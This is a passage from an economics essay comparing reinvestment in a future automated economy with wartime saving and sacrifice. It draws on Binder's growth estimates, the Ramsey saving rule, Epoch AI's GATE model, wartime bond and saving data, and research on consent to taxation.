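The example uses 0.6 because Binder calculates roughly that figure for an automated version of the American economy. He explains his method in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts. His main source is the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He combines them with official figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how quickly these wear out.

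With only one industry the calculation would be short. Suppose that a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, and that it takes 80 cents' worth of capital to produce, of which 5 cents' worth wears out each year. That leaves 45 cents to spend on new capital, so the industry can grow at a rate of 45/80, or about 0.56 a year:

maximum growth rate = (1 − materials − wear) / capital

The principle is the same with 398 industries, but they depend on each other's output. Steel mills need machinery, for example, and machinery makers need steel. Binder therefore looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, with no consumption and no surplus of anything. There is only one such mix, and its growth rate is the highest the economy can sustain.

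He then adds the cost of replacing workers. He assumes that a robot body costs 30,000 dollars and, working around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. He also assumes that a server costs 425,000 dollars, including its share of the data centre, and supplies enough computing to replace about 130 employees. These are guesses, since no such machines exist yet, but the result is not very sensitive to them. At today's operating hours, robots that cost ten times as much and AI systems that need ten times as much computing would reduce the maximum rate from 0.56 to 0.33.

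Each row of the table below adds a further cost to the rows above it.

| Maximum growth rate per year | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier minerals and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

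After all the adjustments, the economy doubles in 1.5 years if plants keep today's hours and in 1.2 years if they run around the clock. Binder expects a robot economy to double somewhat faster than that, since robots could do maintenance more quickly than people.

In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction would rise from 5 to 20 per cent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent, while robots would make up only 1.4 per cent. The estimate does not seem to depend on conditions unique to the United States. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and free labour. The result for the United States was 0.54, and the others ranged from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable.

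Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in their 2025 note for Forethought. They estimate that the number of robots in an automated economy could at first double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six. One of their methods divides the value that American manufacturing adds in a year by the value of its physical capital. They infer a doubling time of about two years from the resulting ratio of about 0.48, and they expect AI management to shorten that time to a year or less.

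Their other method starts from what a humanoid robot could earn. If it works day and night and is as productive as the best human workers, it might do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require many new factories, and building them in weeks instead of years would be very expensive. After accounting for this and for cheaper design and management, they again arrive at about a year. They call both estimates rough and put less weight on this one. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he was one of the two people who suggested the first method to them.

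### Starting from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the American economy currently lacks. Binder therefore also modelled the transition, this time with 71 industries. As in the example above, consumption stays at today's level and all other output goes into whatever speeds up growth the most. He measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and energy production is slow to expand.

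If plants keep their present hours, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 1.9 years later. If they run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years and the second 1.4. The first doubling is slower in both cases because the industries that make machines are still small. In the round-the-clock case, reinvestment passes 60 per cent of output by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. The share rises faster than in the simple example, probably in part because Binder counts the replacement of worn-out capital as reinvestment. He does not think any real society would hold consumption constant for so long.

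He also calculated how long the first doubling takes if reinvestment cannot exceed a given share of output. The times below are in years and assume that plants run around the clock. The delay is the time between spending money on new capital and being able to use it.

| Highest share reinvested | No delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
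| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | about 5.6 |

Reinvesting about half of output, similar to the war shares, would bring nearly all the speed that reinvestment can bring in the first years. Raising the share from 30 to 50 per cent saves about a year, raising it from 50 to 70 saves about two months, and going beyond 70 saves almost nothing. The gains shrink because the real economy cannot readily switch from consumer goods to machines. When people give up restaurant meals, that does not produce turbines. Machinery makers would have to grow to 16 times their present share of output to reach the fastest-growing mix, and they need machinery to grow. The simple model leaves out this limit by assuming that every unit of output can become a machine, so in that model a higher reinvestment share always speeds growth.

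Much smaller shares would also start the process. In a simplified version of the model, investors put a fixed share of today's output each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 per cent, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent. As in the example with constant consumption, a low starting share delays the growth but does not prevent it.

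Converting existing factories, which AI writers find promising in the wartime record, contributes little here. Binder included in his model the option to dismantle old buildings and equipment and reuse the parts, and this brought the first doubling forward by a few months at most. American fixed capital is worth about 50 trillion dollars, but much of it is housing, shops and hospitals. People are using most of this capital, and little of it would be useful in a factory.

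Binder's model holds consumption constant by assumption, but a market might not. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, making physical goods more expensive for a time. Someone who wanted to buy a house or a car then might well have to go without. Arithmetically, nobody's consumption needs to fall, but it would take some luck or policy to keep every household's from falling.

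### Gross and net reinvestment

A high reinvestment share produces less growth than it seems to if machines wear out quickly. Suppose that a unit of capital produces 0.8 units of output a year and that a fifth of it wears out. Then A is 0.6, and the first 25 per cent of gross output only keeps the capital stock from shrinking:

growth rate = 0.8 × gross share − 0.2

If this economy reinvests half of its gross output, it doubles in 3.5 years. If it instead replaces worn-out capital first and puts half of the remaining output into new capital, it doubles in 2.3 years. At a gross share of 42 per cent, the American war share in 1944, doubling takes about five years. If half of the capital wore out every year instead of a fifth, replacement alone would take more than 60 per cent of gross output, so a society that reinvested half would become poorer.

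The official figures Binder uses suggest that equipment loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 per cent. A rate of one fifth for all capital is therefore pessimistic by ordinary standards, though perhaps not for computer chips, which lose value mainly because better ones come out. Binder's growth rates already subtract measured depreciation, but he argues that, because he assumes fixed technology, the part due to obsolescence should not really count. Obsolescence would matter a great deal in an economy where AI systems kept improving the hardware. Machines that run day and night may also wear out sooner. Binder estimates that this would take about 0.025 off his round-the-clock rate, or 0.09 if the machines never stopped.

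Fast growth can also shrink the gap between gross and net. Suppose an economy grows at 0.6 a year and every machine in it fails after exactly five years. The machines failing this year were built when the economy was a twentieth of its present size, so replacing them takes only about 5 per cent of current production. But fast growth might also favour equipment that does not last. For the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designed a solar power system to work for one year, compared with about 25 for present installations, because a flimsier system takes much less energy to make and can therefore multiply faster.

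A future reinvestment share, like Harrison's Soviet war share, also depends on which prices are used to measure it. Binder forecasts physical output rather than GDP because he expects mass-produced goods to become exponentially cheaper. If machines become cheap while childcare by humans does not, machines could make up 90 per cent of output at today's prices but a far smaller part of what people spend. Anyone who compares a future reinvestment share with a war share would therefore have to say which prices they mean.

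### What could lower A

Energy is the tightest physical limit in Binder's work. His round-the-clock rate of 0.79, before delays and resource costs, assumes today's mix of fuels. But building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At the costs he projects for 2030, the rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

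The fourth part of the series starts from production methods better suited to cheap robot labour, for which the maximum rate is 1.15. Switching to solar power reduces it to 0.48. Free energy would raise it only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks the energy limit could eventually loosen a great deal. He estimates that a solar power system designed for rapid reproduction could double within weeks, though this would require decades' worth of engineering advances and some types of solar cell not yet produced at large scale.

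Metals matter much less. Binder expects that, over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would come to need two or three times as much capital per tonne, and mining iron about one and a half times as much. Together these increases would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Construction delays slow growth because capital tied up in an unfinished factory could have been multiplying elsewhere, and the faster the economy grows, the more delays slow it. An average wait of six months between paying for a structure and using it lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a wait of two years lowers it to 0.49. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average wait is about half the building time because builders use materials gradually.

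Computer chips are harder to assess. Another reader suspected that chip production would be the real bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings, because it is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder doubts this, since chips make up a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs. But he says that he has not looked into it in detail, and that his industry categories may be too broad to show the problem. A part that accounts for 1 per cent of costs can still stop a whole production line if it runs short. Input-output tables in general can miss this risk, because they record how much of each product an industry buys but not how hard it is to make ten times as much.

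Solar power, slow construction and a shortage of chips could together easily push A down to 0.3. That would slow the process, but a society that started by reinvesting 20 per cent of its output and held its consumption constant would still be reinvesting half in less than five years.

Incomplete automation could limit compounding more, because it would bring back diminishing returns. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone who did the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This is the strictest case, in which extra work on one task can never make up for a lack of another. In a task model that Trammell and Korinek review, limited substitution between tasks (an elasticity of one half, where zero means none) would raise the ceiling from 20-fold to 400-fold. Output would still have a ceiling, as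 it does in the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), where no amount of capital can push output beyond a certain level when labour and capital cannot easily replace each other.

Binder expects people to have automated the remaining tasks before the economy grows 20-fold. They might have less than eight years to do it, the time output takes to grow 20-fold in the example with constant consumption and A at 0.6.

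The tasks that remain might also be mostly in consumer services rather than industry. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines could then keep multiplying while the need for human labour limited the supply of things people want to consume. A high reinvestment share would be easy to reach in that economy, since there would be little else to do with the output, but households would have less to gain from it.

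## Temporary sacrifice and open-ended saving

From 1942 to 1945 Americans let their consumption lag far behind output, as people in an automated economy would have to do for a few years. But they expected the war to end and could look forward to spending their savings afterward. If that is why they accepted the sacrifice, the war is weak evidence about saving that has no end date. The longer reinvestment would hold consumption down, the weaker that evidence is.

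### What Americans did with money they could not spend

American households saved 7 per cent of their after-tax income in 1940 and 28 per cent in 1944. By 1947 the share was slightly lower than before the war. The yearly figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal saving as a percentage of disposable personal income*.

| 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
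| 6.8% | 13.9% | 26.2% | 27.7% | 27.9% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 6.3% |

One reason is that there was less to buy. The government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942 and restricted house building and many household appliances. These are the purchases people can most easily put off. A family can drive a five-year-old car for another three years, for example. Official figures count a car as consumption in the year somebody buys it, so at first they overstate the loss from going without new cars. But the loss grows as old cars break down and young couples go on living with their parents.

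The economic historian Gillian Brunet (2021), in *War, Pandemic, and Household Saving*, roughly estimated how much each cause contributed to excess saving, which she defines as saving above 7.5 per cent of after-tax income. This excess came to $111.5 billion for 1941 to 1945, or 16.8 per cent of income. Restrictions on consumption explain about a quarter of it. War production explains about a fifth, because it raised incomes faster than people raised their spending. Real after-tax income grew by 38 per cent between 1940 and 1943. Official encouragement to save explains perhaps a tenth, although Brunet thinks anything from nothing to a fifth is plausible. Much of the rest may reflect uncertainty and the expectation of higher taxes.

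Robert Higgs, an economic historian sceptical of wartime prosperity, gives the restrictions more weight. He argues in an article for FEE, a free-market foundation, that households had saved far more than they would have chosen to, and quickly stopped doing so when the war ended. The saving rate alone cannot show how much the restrictions mattered, because rationing, patriotic appeals and the danger itself all faded at about the same time. Ireland and Sweden, which were neutral, provide a partial test. *Household behaviour under rationing* describes a similar pattern in both countries, as well as in Britain and the United States, where households held their savings in liquid form and spent heavily once rationing eased. Ireland and Sweden had no war to pay for, so shortages alone were probably enough to raise saving a good deal.

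War bonds turned part of this saving into a promise of later consumption. The Series E bond, the main one for households, ran for ten years and paid 2.9 per cent a year. Employers could deduct the price from wages, and more than half of all soldiers and non-farm employees were paying this way in June 1944, according to Brunet. More than 85 million Americans bought bonds during the war (Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, 2023). Most people also had savings they could reach more quickly. Private savers put aside $172 billion between December 1941 and December 1945, of which 35 per cent went into bank deposits, 31 per cent into government securities and 12 per cent into cash, according to Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski's *Assessing the Effects of the WWII Bond Campaigns on Household Savings*.

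After the war, much of this money helped to pay for cars and houses. In Brunet's *After the War*, 10 per cent more wartime saving is associated with 3.6 to 7.6 per cent more housing units in the years that followed. Higgs points out that households as a whole never spent more than they earned, even in 1947. These findings are compatible because someone who cashes a bond to buy a newly built house exchanges one asset for another, which does not lower the official saving rate. People who already had money in the bank could also spend more of their wages.

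The nation as a whole had saved much less than its households. Historical Statistics of the United States gives a household saving rate of 20.6 per cent for 1945 but a net national rate of 3.9 per cent. The government had borrowed the households' savings and spent them on the war, so a war bond was a claim on future taxpayers, with very little new productive capital behind it. Consumer prices then rose by about a third between 1945 and 1948, so a bond bought in 1945 had lost roughly a fifth of its purchasing power by 1948, even with interest. Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski's *Inflation, War Bonds, and the Rise of Republicans in the 1950s* finds that these losses contributed to a backlash against the governing Democrats.

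Reinvestment could offer savers a better bargain than wartime saving did, because a share in a robot factory is a claim on something that will be producing goods when the saver wants to spend. Early shortages would also mostly affect purchases that people can postpone, such as cars and houses, which need the same steel, machinery and builders as robots, power plants and factories. But war bonds paid out on a fixed date, and rationing was bound to end some time after the fighting did. An owner of robots would have no such date unless somebody set one.

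### Temporary and permanent government spending

Economists have a standard argument for why people respond differently to a short burden and a lasting one. Suppose that a household earns 100 a year and the government takes 40 of it for four years. If the household can borrow and lend at 3 per cent, it can spread the loss over all later years and consume only about 4.5 less in each:

40 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 4)) ≈ 4.5

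If the government takes 40 every year for good, borrowing is no help and consumption has to fall by the full 40.

Robert Barro's *Output Effects of Government Purchases* (1980) applied this reasoning to war spending. A country can borrow from its future only through foreigners. If everybody tries to keep consuming during a war, goods run short and the rate of return rises. The higher return encourages people to work more while output is especially valuable and to put off other uses of it. A permanent increase in government purchases has little effect on the rate of return, because people consume less. Barro therefore expected temporary purchases to raise output by more than permanent ones, though by less than the government spends.

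He tested this by dividing American defence spending into a lasting part and a temporary part due to wars. The temporary part did have the larger effect on output, although the 1980 results contradicted some of his more specific predictions about expectations. *Macroeconomic Effects from Government Purchases and Taxes*, his later paper with Charles Redlick, found that lasting spending had the larger effect. An extra dollar of temporary defence spending raised output by 60 to 70 cents over two years, and a lasting increase raised it by 10 to 20 cents more. In these estimates, most of the spending not matched by extra output came out of private investment, which fits the collapse of American investment during the war.

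The evidence for the effect on output is mixed, but the point about consumption does not depend on it. Barro used that point to warn against applying wartime figures to peacetime. In a column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The multiplier in wartime* (2009), he estimated that a dollar of war spending raised output by 80 cents, and argued that ordinary government spending would raise it by substantially less. One of his reasons was that people had expected part of the war spending to be temporary, and so had not cut their own spending by much.

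Reinvestment differs from both of Barro's cases because it makes people richer. A war, short or long, leaves households with less to consume, and they want to spread that loss over time. With reinvestment, if A, the net output-capital ratio, is 0.6, a household that gives up one unit of consumption can have 1.8 units a year later, which is a strong reason to wait. But the household also expects to be many times richer in ten years, which is a reason to consume more now. Which reason is stronger depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer.

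### How long consumption would stay down

How long the sacrifice lasts is easier to calculate. In the simple model, an economy that reinvests a share s of its output grows at rate s × A. Suppose that s jumps overnight from 20 to 80 per cent. Consumption falls from 80 to 20 per cent of output, a quarter of its old level, and then grows at a rate of 0.8A. It is back where it started when growth has multiplied it by four:

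e^(0.8At) = 4, so t = ln 4 / (0.8A)

Without the jump, consumption would also have grown, at a rate of 0.2A. The high-saving path gains on the low-saving one at the difference between the two rates, so it overtakes after

t = ln 4 / (0.6A)

With A at 0.6, consumption regains its old level after 2.9 years and overtakes the low-saving path after 3.9 years. The United States was at war for about 3.7 years. The table also gives these times for a smaller jump in saving, from 20 to 50 per cent.

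| A | Jump to 80%: regains old level | Jump to 80%: overtakes | Jump to 50%: regains old level | Jump to 50%: overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 23 | 9.4 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 46 | 19 | 31 |

A sudden jump to reinvesting 80 per cent of output would cut consumption by three-quarters. That is at least as bad as what Soviet civilians went through, and they had an invasion as a reason to accept the hardship. A jump to 50 per cent would cut consumption by 37.5 per cent, roughly double the wartime fall in British household consumption. A society could avoid any fall by holding consumption steady and reinvesting all growth, so a sudden jump is an especially demanding way to raise the share.

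These recovery times are somewhat too short for an economy that starts with today's mix of industries. In Binder's simulations of the transition, the first doubling takes 2.4 to 5.6 years even at such high shares, compared with 1.4 years in the simple model. Real consumption might therefore take one to four years longer to recover. Even after consumption catches up with the low-saving path, it takes more time to make up for what people lost earlier. With A at 0.6, total consumption since the jump takes six years to match the total on the low-saving path.

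The high share of reinvestment may well have to last for decades if growth is to stay fast, but these figures show that the sacrifice in consumption need not. This answers a common objection to the wartime comparison, that war shares near one half lasted two or three years and nobody has shown that people would tolerate decades of reinvestment. The wartime sacrifice lasted as long as the high share did, because a society that was still spending 42 per cent of its output on weapons had 42 per cent less for everything else. In the automated economy with A at 0.6, people who still reinvest 80 per cent after ten years consume nine times as much as they would have on the low-saving path.

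If A is 0.1, the objection is right. People would live below their old standard for 17 years and wait 23 years to come out ahead, by which time many of those who made the sacrifice would be dead. No war economy is a precedent for a sacrifice that long. Even if A is 0.6, people might not keep reinvesting the same share once the hard years were over. At any time they could go back to reinvesting 20 per cent and immediately quadruple their consumption. That temptation would remain just as strong as they became richer, although they would lose less by giving in to it.

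### How much a patient society would save

How large a share people should choose is an old question in economics. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation ought to save. The modern version of his answer starts from two features of people's tastes:

- ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. If ρ is 0.02, they care about 2 per cent less for each year they have to wait.
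- η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The value of one more unit is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption. If η is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit. If η is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

Whoever gives up a unit of consumption and invests it has e^(At) units to consume t years later. On the best possible path, nobody can gain by moving a little consumption forward or back in time. This requires the value of an extra unit to fall at exactly the rate that waiting pays after allowing for impatience, A − ρ. If consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at rate ηg. So

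ηg = A − ρ

In the simple model, growth also equals s × A. Putting that in place of g gives the Ramsey saving rule:

s = (1 − ρ/A) / η

The table shows the share of net output that the rule gives for different tastes and technologies.

| A | ρ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 97% | 64% | 48% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
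| 0.1 | 0.02 | 80% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% |

When ρ is small compared with A, the share is close to 1/η. Making the machines more productive then hardly changes it, because the higher return encourages saving nearly as much as the greater future wealth discourages it. Most of the disagreement about saving is therefore about η. With η at 2 and ρ at 0.1, the rule happens to give 42 per cent, the same as the American wartime share, even though it doesn't assume a war.

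Binder uses the rule in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He puts the relevant estimates of η between about 1 and 2, and cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. In his main example, if plants run around the clock with stops for maintenance, consumption lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the economy doubles every 2.2 years. If plants never stop, consumption lowers the rate from 0.95 to 0.57, and the economy doubles every 1.2 years. These growth rates match an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.1, and imply that people reinvest 54 to 60 per cent of output.

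That is as much as a war economy spent on fighting, but Binder's calculation shows what would be best for people with these tastes, not what they would do. Americans saved 4.6 per cent of their after-tax income in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. That does not refute the rule, since companies also save for their owners, and extra capital earns diminishing returns as long as machines need workers. But nobody has seen people follow the rule under the conditions for which it gives such high shares. The estimates of η come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year and may be a poor guide to how people would feel about becoming thirty times richer in a decade.

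### Optimal investment in the GATE model

Epoch AI built a more detailed version of this calculation in *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI gradually takes over human tasks. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, computer chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital. The planner maximises the discounted value of a typical household's consumption. By default, ρ is 5 per cent and η is 1.45. Epoch AI based η partly on a review of 2,735 published estimates, whose American average implies an η of about 1.7. The review also found that households in richer countries are more willing to shift consumption over time, which suggests that η falls as people grow richer.

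As AI takes over more tasks, the economy in GATE comes to behave like the one in the simple model. With these preferences and A at 0.6, the Ramsey rule would give a share of 63 per cent. But the planner starts in 2025, when people still do most tasks, so the model's results concern the investment needed to reach automation rather than reinvestment afterwards.

Even so, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). The figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. When Potlogea and Ho instead assumed a planner who saw an even chance that AI could never do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and who undervalued research, the figure fell to about 15 per cent.

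The five largest cloud computing companies spent roughly $380 billion on capital goods in 2025, and one estimate for 2026 is $755 billion, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The 2025 amount is about 1.5 per cent of what GATE's planner would have spent. Potlogea and Ho do not claim to know why the gap is so large, but they mention that companies may capture only a small part of the benefits, that investors may expect regulation or punitive taxes, and that people tend to assume things will stay normal. They also accept that investors may have noticed an error in the model. One possible error is the assumption that AI can replace all human labour without robots, which Epoch AI gave as a reason the model's early spending is unrealistic.

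Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason not to treat a planner's best choice as a forecast. The planner acts for everyone, knows the technology fairly well and expects to keep whatever it builds. Real savers have none of these advantages, and the expectation of keeping what is built matters a great deal.

### Fear of losing what one has saved

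People have less reason to save if they may not be around to enjoy the result, or if someone may take it from them. Suppose that in each year there is a constant risk h that savers lose everything. The chance that they still have their savings after t years is e^(−ht), which shrinks just as the weight on the future does with impatience. The risk therefore simply adds to ρ:

s = (1 − (ρ + h)/A) / η

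The table gives the saving share for η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.02. A zero means people would save nothing and rather run down their capital.

| Yearly risk of losing everything | A = 0.6 | A = 0.3 | A = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 62% | 53% |
| 5% | 59% | 51% | 20% |
| 10% | 53% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% | 42% | 18% | 0% |
| 50% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

A yearly risk of 10 per cent means an even chance of losing everything within seven years. That risk would end all saving if A were 0.1, but if A were 0.6 it would only lower the share saved from 64 to 53 per cent, because the machines would produce as much as was invested in them before the disaster was likely to come. Binder accepts that the risk of catastrophe or political upheaval could raise ρ enough to matter. On these figures, the risk would have to be very high to push the share much below the American war share, as long as A is near 0.6.

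Wartime danger gave people a reason to consume less, since weapons could reduce the danger, but a danger that more machines cannot reduce makes people want to consume while they can.

A saver loses a robot factory whether a catastrophe destroys it or a government seizes it, but the robots in a seized factory go on working. Fear of confiscation can therefore make private owners reinvest less than would be good for the country. An ordinary tax does less to discourage saving. If the government takes half of all returns and A is 0.6, savers face an effective A of 0.3, and the share of their remaining income that they save falls only from 64 to 62 per cent. But since they have only half the income, their saving is 31 per cent of output, and total reinvestment depends on what the government does with its half. The inflation that reduced the real value of war bonds was a mild form of confiscation,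 and people who had lived through it would have had good reason to ask for better terms next time.

### What the machines would be for

A more basic objection is that people value machines, such as those in a steel mill, only because they eventually lead to something people want to consume. An economy that forever builds machines to build more machines would be pointless, so perhaps growth cannot go far beyond what people want to consume.

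The objection is sound against a reinvestment share of 100 per cent, since a society that stuck to it would starve. The Ramsey rule fails in this way if η is 1 and people do not discount the future at all, because it then gives a share of 100 per cent. Whatever date people choose for starting to consume, they could do better by waiting a little longer, and if they always wait they never consume anything. Ramsey thought it wrong to discount later generations' enjoyment. He avoided the paradox by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and that saving stops mattering once people reach it.

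At any constant share below 100 per cent, consumption grows as fast as the stock of machines, so people who reinvest 80 per cent only delay consumption and soon consume more than they otherwise would have. It is less clear that they would care about consuming so much. If η is 2, raising consumption to ten times today's level brings nine tenths of the benefit that unlimited growth could bring. With A at 0.6 and ρ at 0.02, a society that followed the rule would reach that level in about eight years. Under the rule it would still reinvest 48 per cent, but by then it could ignore the rule with little loss of benefit.

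In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell used horses to illustrate how getting more of the same goods can eventually add little value. If people could consume only horses, ten would be better than five, but no number of horses would be as good as what a middle-class American now has. He thinks new products, such as pills that stop ageing, can prevent this satiation by giving people new reasons to want more. If so, the value of continued reinvestment depends on invention as well as on the number of machines, and the simple model does not include invention.

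Owners may also value machines for reasons other than consumption, such as keeping up with a rival power. Trammell expects military competition to sustain growth even if people would prefer to slow down and make the world safer. He thinks growth will more likely than not reach about ten times its current rate within fifty years. He gives about even odds to growth much faster than that, because he thinks satiation, caution and shortages roughly balance the effect of competition.

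A society without such rivals could also treat reinvestment as a temporary effort, much as the Allies treated the war. With A at 0.6, it could raise reinvestment from 20 to 80 per cent of output for 4.8 years, by which time output would be ten times as large, and then return to 20 per cent. Consumption would fall by three quarters at first, then reach ten times its old level once reinvestment returned to 20 per cent. Reinvesting 20 per cent throughout would take 19 years to increase output tenfold.

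## Consent to sacrifice under an existential threat

Just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, 97 per cent of Americans approved of going to war with Japan, according to Gallup. With that much support, the government could ask for large sacrifices. People who think their country may be conquered compare higher taxes with life after a defeat, not with life before the war. A society deciding whether to build more robots would normally have the much more pleasant alternative of building fewer and consuming more.

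### Why people comply

Fear of defeat does not fully explain why individuals contribute, because one person's taxes do not decide a war and a tax evader enjoys victory as much as anyone. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) argues in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* that people accept such burdens when they think the government is trustworthy, meaning that it keeps its promises, decides by fair procedures and catches those who try to avoid their share. When people volunteer on these terms, for example for military service, she calls it contingent consent. Her term for doing what the law requires, such as paying tax, mainly out of confidence and duty is quasi-voluntary compliance.

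Levi expects people who consider a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate to obey only under coercion. She expects those who trust it to obey if they believe that it will make others obey too, and those who also accept the principles behind its policies to obey without that assurance. She admits that testing this properly would be extremely hard, because nobody can experimentally vary a population's trust in its government.

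People who were willing to contribute also become less willing when they discover that others are not contributing, as Levi (1997) argues in *The Contingencies of Consent*.

Canada is the clearest example in Levi's *Giving and Refusing Consent* (1997), because the whole country faced the same enemies. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers in the world wars, while French speakers resisted. The federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and French-speaking recruits had reason to fear that officers would give orders only in English. Many also believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. When the government imposed it anyway in 1917, French speakers were furious, and their draft evasion infuriated English speakers. So even a world war did not produce consent among people who distrusted the government and did not regard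 the war as their own.

The American government did not always share the burden fairly either. Atkinson and Fahey (2022), in *Ain't No Fortunate Son*, compared recruitment between counties using records of 9.2 million members of the wartime forces. The army took fewer conscripts than expected from counties that had narrowly voted for Roosevelt and for Democrats in Congress. Atkinson and Fahey attribute the total shortfall of about 139,000 soldiers to politicians' fear of losing elections. Most voters could hardly have noticed this. In Levi's account, consent depends on whether people believe the burden is shared fairly, so unfairness they don't notice need not weaken it.

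### Conscription and taxes on the rich

The state conscripted young men while factory owners stayed at home and profited from war orders, an injustice that everybody could see. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* that this is why taxes on the rich rose so steeply in the twentieth century. In peacetime, people disagree about whether fairness means one tax rate for all or higher rates for those who can afford them. Mass war added what they call a compensatory argument, that if the state demands more of the poor in one way, it should demand more of the rich in another. This argument could persuade even people who normally preferred a single rate.

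To test the idea, they collected top income tax rates from 1800 to 2013 in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. They counted a country as mobilised for mass war when it was fighting another state and had at least 2 per cent of its population in the military, a threshold given in Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*. Using data at five-year intervals, they then compared how top rates changed in countries that had mobilised and those that had not.

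*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) estimates in its main comparison that mobilisation for war raised the top tax rate by about 17 percentage points. This comparison allows for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them, but the estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, roughly 4 to 30 points. Accounting instead for each country's previous tax rate gives a more precise estimate of 15 points. Giving all men the vote had no clear effect, and high inequality did not lead to higher taxes on the rich.

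These estimates show that taxes rose after mobilisation, but not why. The timing of events in Canada is better evidence of that. As late as April 1917 the finance minister rejected an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded a "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced an income tax bill. At the election that autumn, even the governing side promised that "wealth will be conscripted".

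Ordinary people also paid much more tax, though not in the same proportion. The table shows total British taxes as a percentage of income, from wartime estimates that Scheve and Stasavage cite.

| Yearly income | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 56.7% | 90.7% |

Other researchers doubt that the effect was so general. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and argue that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found some evidence that countries whose physical capital was severely damaged by war increased progressive taxes much less. In his case study of West Germany, politicians worried that high taxes on the rich would leave too little money for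 rebuilding. German industry had survived surprisingly well, but the politicians did not clearly see that at the time.

Haffert's finding matters most for a self-expanding economy, where the conflict between fair taxation and investment would be permanent. During the war, taxes that discouraged private investment did little harm to the war effort, since planners wanted the steel and labour for weapons anyway. A government that wanted more robots would hesitate to tax the investors paying for them, although a heavy tax on their gains might be what persuaded everyone else that the policy was fair.

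The compensatory argument would also be weaker without conscription. Scheve and Stasavage think that drones and precision weapons have already made a repeat of the twentieth-century tax increases unlikely, because states no longer need mass armies. An automated economy would need even fewer soldiers. The argument could still apply in another form, since the theory covers any case in which a state favours the rich. If a government gave robot companies cheap land or guaranteed their debts, voters could fairly ask for something in return.

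### What Americans thought of their taxes

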